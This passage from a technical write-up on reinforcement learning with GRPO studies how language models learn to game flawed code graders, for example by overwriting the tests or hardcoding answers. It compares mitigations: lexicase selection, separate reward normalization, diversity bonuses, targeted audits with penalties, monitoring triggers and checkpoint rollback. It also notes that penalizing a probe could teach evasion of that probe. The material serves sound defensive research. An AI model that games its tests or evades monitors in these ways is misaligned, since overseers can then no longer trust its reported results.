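| Honest, works only on duplicates | 4 | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Overwrites the tests | 1, 2, 3, 4 | not present | 100% | 45% |

Lexicase eliminates the hardcoded program because an honest one passes the same tests and more. It also protects the third program, which passes only one test. But a program that disables every test can't fail any of them, so it wins every time. Even an honest program that passed all four tests would only tie with it.

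The fifth case changes this because it adds information about honesty. Honest programs then win 55% of the time, even though none passes all the tests. Checking that case first every time would exclude the exploit completely, but any honest program the check misjudged would also lose every time.

Lexicase can protect an exploit aimed at the hardest test in the same way it protects an honest specialist. If a program hardcoded the answer to test 4, it would tie with the third program and take half of that program's share.

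*Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (2023) combines lexicase selection with gradient training, but no published version of GRPO appears to use it. A designer could set each rollout's reward to its chance of being selected. The environment would then have to run every test instead of stopping at the first failure. In a related experiment, Wong and colleagues rewarded the fraction of tests passed and got no clear result.

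Selection would take little compute at this scale, since choosing 16 parents from 16 rollouts with 50 tests takes at most 12,800 comparisons. For much larger numbers of tests, *DALex* (2024) offers a faster method that selects nearly the same candidates.

### Normalizing each objective separately

A designer who has a measure of honesty can add it to the proxy reward, but GRPO may then largely ignore it. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward with the largest spread dominates the sum. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalizes every reward separately before adding them:

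$$A_i = \sum_{m} \frac{r_{i,m} - \bar r_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here r_{i,m} is rollout i's score on objective m, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group. Both correlations in the example are then 0.71.

In one test, models translated English into Japanese with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Llama-3.2-3B trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A separate judge model preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, and preferred the GRPO translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time.

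The same idea could combine rewards for passing and for honesty. Suppose that, in the earlier group of 12 exploits and four honest attempts, the honesty score adds only 0.05 to the reward of each honest attempt. With GRPO, each exploit gets an advantage of +0.47 and each honest failure gets −2.08. With MO-GRPO, each exploit gets −0.10, the honest success gets +2.21 and each honest failure gets −0.35, so the honest attempts gain overall.

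Like dividing by σ, separate normalization amplifies the noise in honesty scores when all rollouts are equally honest. It also can't help if none of the objectives measures honesty. Ichihara and colleagues tested neglected objectives that were already part of the reward, which is an easier problem than an exploit that no objective detects.

### Regularization and diversity in image models

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines selective regularization with a diversity technique to train image models. A typical exploit in this setting is a noisy picture that scores well on the one feature the reward measures, such as readable text.

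GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. It calculates an image's uncertainty score by subtracting its average rank under two other reward models from its rank under the proxy reward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy reward but only 40% and 30% on the other two gets a score of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. GARDO also resets the reference model periodically so the penalty doesn't limit later improvement.

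The diversity technique multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training to follow detailed prompts. The quality score comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

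| Method | Proxy reward | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| The same, without division by σ | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, without division by σ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity technique | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

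Selective regularization accounted for most of the recovery in quality, raising it from 6.91 to 8.61. The diversity technique raised quality by another 0.66 and accounted for most of the gain in diversity. An ordinary KL penalty preserved quality even better, but the model learned less of the task in the same number of steps.

He, Ye and colleagues didn't test the diversity technique without the regularization in these image experiments. They tested it alone only on a toy problem with several clusters of high reward, where it found every cluster, including one that the original model rarely produced. The toy problem had no exploit, so the result shows better coverage but doesn't show that the technique favors honest solutions.

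No published experiment appears to test a diversity technique alone on a language model whose grader has a known exploit. The closest is Chen and colleagues' grade-school mathematics experiment, in which the model padded correct answers with irrelevant text to earn the diversity bonus. The grader in that experiment judged final answers correctly, and the exploit came from the diversity objective.

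## Counting the compute and choosing a combination

The LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B is a convenient reference for comparing compute. Its 200 steps of 256 rollouts took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, which is about 12 GPU-hours in total and 3.6 GPU-minutes per step. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the run produced 51,200 rollouts in 3,200 groups.

### What each technique adds to the run

Distance measures take little compute. A small model computes 51,200 embeddings, and the 120 pairs in each group give 384,000 distances over the run. Team-GRPO reuses these distances, so it needs no further model calls. But if a judge scores each group as a whole, Gao and colleagues' method needs one extra call for each rollout it leaves out, which adds 51,200 calls to the original 3,200.

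Clustering rollouts by strategy, as Hu and colleagues do in *Rewarding the Rare*, takes one judge call per group, or 3,200 in total. Judging every rollout separately takes 51,200 calls. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in calls, because both approaches read the same answers, which total up to 79 million tokens at a maximum of 1,536 tokens per answer.

A probe needs the policy's internal activations. Runs that stored them took about 3.5 hours on five H200s, or 17.5 GPU-hours, which is 46% more than the reference run. Training four independent copies of the model takes 48 GPU-hours.

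Building an archive can require more sampling than the training run it protects. Moussa and colleagues generated 72 candidates per question. At that rate, the 992 LeetCode training problems would require 71,424 candidates, 40% more than the number of answers sampled in the reference run. Generating them requires no weight updates, and several runs from the same base model could share the archive.

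### Larger groups

If 1% of rollouts are honest attempts, a group of K contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^K. The table also gives the chance that the group contains an honest success when 20% of honest attempts pass. The last column keeps 16 prompts per step and assumes compute grows in proportion to the number of rollouts.

| Group size | Contains an honest attempt | Contains an honest success | GPU-hours for 200 steps |
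|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 3% | 12 |
| 64 | 47% | 12% | 48 |
| 299 | 95% | 45% | 224 |
| 1,497 | nearly 100% | 95% | 1,123 |

Keeping the total at 256 rollouts per step avoids the extra compute, but groups of 64 leave only four prompts per step. The policy still averages 2.6 honest attempts per step, whatever the group size.

Larger groups help honest attempts only when another technique rewards those attempts. In a group of 64, if 63 exploits and one honest attempt all pass, every advantage is zero. If the honest attempt fails, its advantage is −7.94, compared with −3.87 for a lone failure in a group of 16.

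*F-GRPO* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a group produces an update but misses a rare correct solution. If a rollout passes with probability p and the rare solution has probability q, this happens with probability

$$(1-q)^K - (p-q)^K - (1-p)^K.$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solution, and the other two remove groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.01, the result is 47% for K = 2, 91% for K = 8, 85% for K = 16 and 53% for K = 64. Common group sizes are among the worst here because very small groups often give no update and very large ones usually contain the rare solution. An update from a group that misses the rare solution can shift probability away from it.

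*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of 8 by default and 16 for hard tasks, and training on prompts that the current model passes 20 to 80% of the time. If the grader is flawed, that filter can select the wrong prompts. For example, if honest attempts pass 20% of the time and an exploit always passes, a prompt stays in that range until exploits make up 75% of its rollouts.

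### Resampling until a group has mixed rewards

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, introduced dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail and samples more prompts until the batch is full. In *DAPO*'s mathematics experiment, the model reached the same performance in fewer updates with dynamic sampling.

If a share s of groups is silent, the program must sample 1/(1−s) groups on average to get one usable group. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight are silent, which means sampling 1.8 groups for each usable one. In the earlier example with 99% exploits, 88% of groups of 16 are silent, so the program needs about 8.3. Filling a batch with 16 usable groups then takes about 2,100 rollouts instead of 256.

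Measured compute overhead varies widely. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating three to nine times as many samples per batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and hindered further gains after accuracy peaked around step 75. Published step counts can understate the compute used because, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, they usually refer to updates, and there may be five times as many sampling steps.

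When exploits dominate, the extra rollouts mostly produce harmful updates. In the earlier example, most usable groups at an exploit share of 99% push the policy away from honest attempts. Plain GRPO would find about two usable groups per step, but dynamic sampling supplies 16. Dynamic sampling therefore speeds up the loss of honest attempts when ordinary training would have almost stopped. This result is derived from the formulas, and none of these papers tested dynamic sampling with a known exploit.

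Dynamic sampling may also hurt earlier, on hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that it amplifies the negative advantages of wrong answers much more than the positive advantages of rare correct ones. If the only answers that pass are occasional exploits, those negative advantages fall on honest attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for narrowing training to problems of medium difficulty and gives harder prompts more rollouts instead. If there is a loophole, the extra rollouts would also give the model more chances to find the exploit on prompts where a lone pass earns the largest advantage.

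Dynamic sampling leaves no silent groups in the final batch, so their share must be recorded before any groups are discarded. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this share as a warning sign and dynamic sampling as the solution, but the share is always zero if a program measures it on the final batch.

### The techniques compared

The table assumes the reference run. A solution is "extinct" when the policy no longer samples it. The table leaves out evolution strategies because they replace GRPO instead of adding to it.

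| Technique | Extra computation | Bias introduced | Acts in an all-pass group? | Can recover an extinct solution? | Needs a monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 64, same number of prompts | 36 GPU-hours | None | No | No | No |
| Dynamic sampling | About 7 extra groups per usable one at 88% silent | Toward prompts with mixed results | No, it discards the group | No | No |
| Virtual rewards (AVSPO) | Almost none | Toward whatever passes | Yes, but reinforces exploits | No | No |
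| Fitness sharing by embedding | 51,200 embeddings | Toward rare answers, plus the baseline's bias | Yes, if the answers differ | No | No |
| *Rewarding the Rare* | 3,200 judge queries | Toward rare strategies that pass | No | No | No |
| Team-GRPO with distances | Arithmetic only, beyond the distances | Toward variety, without the baseline's bias | Yes, if the answers differ | No | No |
| Separate baselines | One label per rollout | Ignores which strategy passes more often | No | No | No, but the labels must separate exploits |
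| Strategy prompts (PSRA) | 6 extra rollouts per prompt at PSRA's 22 | From limits on the importance correction | No | Only if the policy still follows the instruction | To check that it did |
| Four independent copies | 36 GPU-hours | None within a copy | No | Only if another copy kept it | To choose a copy |
| Archive with replay | 71,424 candidates, plus replay | Toward stored solutions | Yes | Yes | To check the entries |
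| Penalty | 51,200 judge calls or 5.5 GPU-hours for a probe | From the monitor's errors | Only if it flags some rollouts and not others | No | Yes |
| Screening | Same as for a penalty | From the monitor's errors | No | No | Yes |

A reasonable combination includes a source of information about which attempts are honest, and adds a diversity technique if honest attempts would otherwise disappear from the sample.

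### Measurements that should trigger a change

The following thresholds are suggestions for the reference run, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at known exploits | More than 1% of rollouts over ten steps | Begin audits with penalties |
| Gap between the training grader and a stricter one | The gap widens and exploits become more common | Begin audits with penalties |
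| Strict pass rate on new problems | It falls while training reward rises | Pause and look for an unknown exploit |
| All-pass groups, before any resampling | They increase without a matching rise in the strict pass rate | Pause and inspect passing answers |
| Honest attempts | Fewer than one per step, or 0.4% | Return to an earlier checkpoint |

At the model's original rate of 0.09%, ten steps would contain about two exploit attempts. A rate of 1% would produce 26, which would be unlikely to happen by chance at the original rate.

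The measurements need to be frequent. Moya and colleagues trained a model in which exploits already made up 56% of accepted answers. After 20 updates and only 320 responses, test acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses a ratio to compare how quickly reward improves on training problems and on new problems. Slower improvement on new problems can be a warning, but the ratio becomes meaningless once training reward levels off. It could also miss an exploit that works on new problems, such as overwriting `run_tests()`, unless a stricter grader scores those problems.

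An even earlier signal may be possible. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that models learn to predict what the grader will accept before they consistently exploit the grader. A probe for this ability forecast the onset and severity of exploits while few were visible. A high score on such a probe could justify closer inspection, but penalizing that score would reward the policy for evading the probe.

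### Before training

Each step in the procedure rests on either experiment or inference.

1. If a stricter grader is affordable for every rollout, use it as the training reward. In the reference environment, models trained without the loophole used the exploit about 0% of the time (experiment).
2. Remove exploits from any fine-tuning data. Khalifa and colleagues recommend this wherever a one-time check is feasible, and a penalty during training otherwise (experiment).
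3. Include easier problems. In the tests by Wong and colleagues, the original model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy one. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed their exploit rates, so the benefit was more than a short delay (experiment). The easier problems should probably stay in the mix throughout, because starting with them brought an earlier onset than many other orderings in a different study.
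4. Compare possible problem orderings before a large run. The simulator built by Deng and colleagues learns from a few smaller runs, and the orderings it found allowed training to continue 96.6% longer without exploits becoming dominant (experiment).
5. Build and check an archive if the run is expensive enough to justify it, and save a checkpoint about every 20 steps (inference). Checkpoints that far apart limit the training lost to the spacing itself to about 1.2 GPU-hours.

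### Early takeover

At this stage, exploits are spreading but most groups still contain both passes and failures. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to allocate a limited number of strict checks in this situation. They resumed a LeetCode run from step 80, when 24% of rollouts were exploits, and trained for another 40 steps.

Their best method checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. An exploit among k passing rollouts in a group of K gets an advantage of √((K−k)/k). With K = 16, the advantage is 3.87 if the exploit is the only pass and 0.26 if it is one of 15. Catching an exploit therefore prevents far more reinforcement when it is the only pass.

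The reward for a caught exploit also matters. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a caught exploit also gets 0.5, a group containing only exploits and failures has equal rewards and produces no update. Li and colleagues instead gave caught exploits −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above one. The update then discourages the exploit as strongly as it would have encouraged it if the exploit had not been caught.

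| Rollouts checked | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploit rate in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 53% |
| A third of passes, groups in random order | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third of passes, fewest-pass groups first | −2.5 | near 0% |
| A fifth of passes, fewest-pass groups first | −2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
| A tenth of passes, fewest-pass groups first | −2.5 | 40–45% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
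| The same eight groups | −2.5 | 0.04% |

Checking a third of passes requires at most 84 checks per step. Starting with the groups that had the fewest passes used about half as many checks as going in random order, because the number of passes fell as the exploit disappeared.

Delay seems to make this harder. In a single pilot run that began at step 120, checking a fifth of passes left the exploit rate at 31%, but one run is only weak evidence about timing. Li and colleagues also saw an exploit return when they used a penalty of −11.5 but checked only a tenth of passes. The rate stayed low for about 15 steps, then climbed to 10%, and reached 45% in a continuation. Their main tests lasted only 40 steps, so the strict checks should continue after the exploit seems to have gone.

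The procedure for an early takeover is therefore as follows.

1. Check at least a fifth of passing rollouts, beginning with the groups that have the fewest passes, and give caught exploits a reward well below that of an honest failure (experiment).
2. Turn off dynamic sampling and virtual rewards for all-pass groups (inference).
3. If the strict check is too slow to use during training but a simple descriptor can identify the exploit, give exploits and other rollouts separate baselines (inference).
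4. Add fitness sharing only once the exploit is more common than its expected long-run share (inference).

### Saturation and checkpoint rollback

Penalties lose most of their effect once nearly every rollout is an exploit, because a group needs at least one honest attempt, even a failed one, to compare with the exploits. The next table shows how often a group in the reference run would include one.

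| Honest share | Groups with an honest attempt |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 per step |
| 0.1% | one every 4 steps |
| 0.01% | one every 39 steps |

When honest attempts make up 1% of rollouts, checking every passing rollout and penalizing the exploits could still reverse the takeover, because a lone honest attempt in a group would get an advantage of +3.87 even if it failed. Below about 0.4%, returning to an earlier checkpoint is probably better. Both conclusions are inferences, because no study cited here compares rolling back with continuing.

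1. Choose a checkpoint from before exploit attempts began to rise. The last checkpoint with few successful exploits may be too late, because the model may already have learned what the grader accepts (inference).
2. Fix the grader, or add the audits and penalties described above, before resuming. When Li and colleagues resumed from step 80 without any checks, the exploit rate rose from 24% to 53%. A rollback alone would probably repeat the takeover (experiment for the continued rise, inference for rollback).
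3. Reset the optimizer, whose stored averages still reflect updates that favored the exploit. If training uses a KL penalty, take the reference model from a checkpoint that precedes the exploit too (inference).
4. If no suitable checkpoint exists, replay checked solutions from an archive or another model until honest attempts reappear, then apply penalties. Replay should continue while the loophole remains, because fine-tuning on an archive once did not preserve its variety during later GRPO training (experiment for variety, inference for honesty).

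Going back from step 120 to step 60 discards 3.6 GPU-hours of training, about a third of the cost of starting again.
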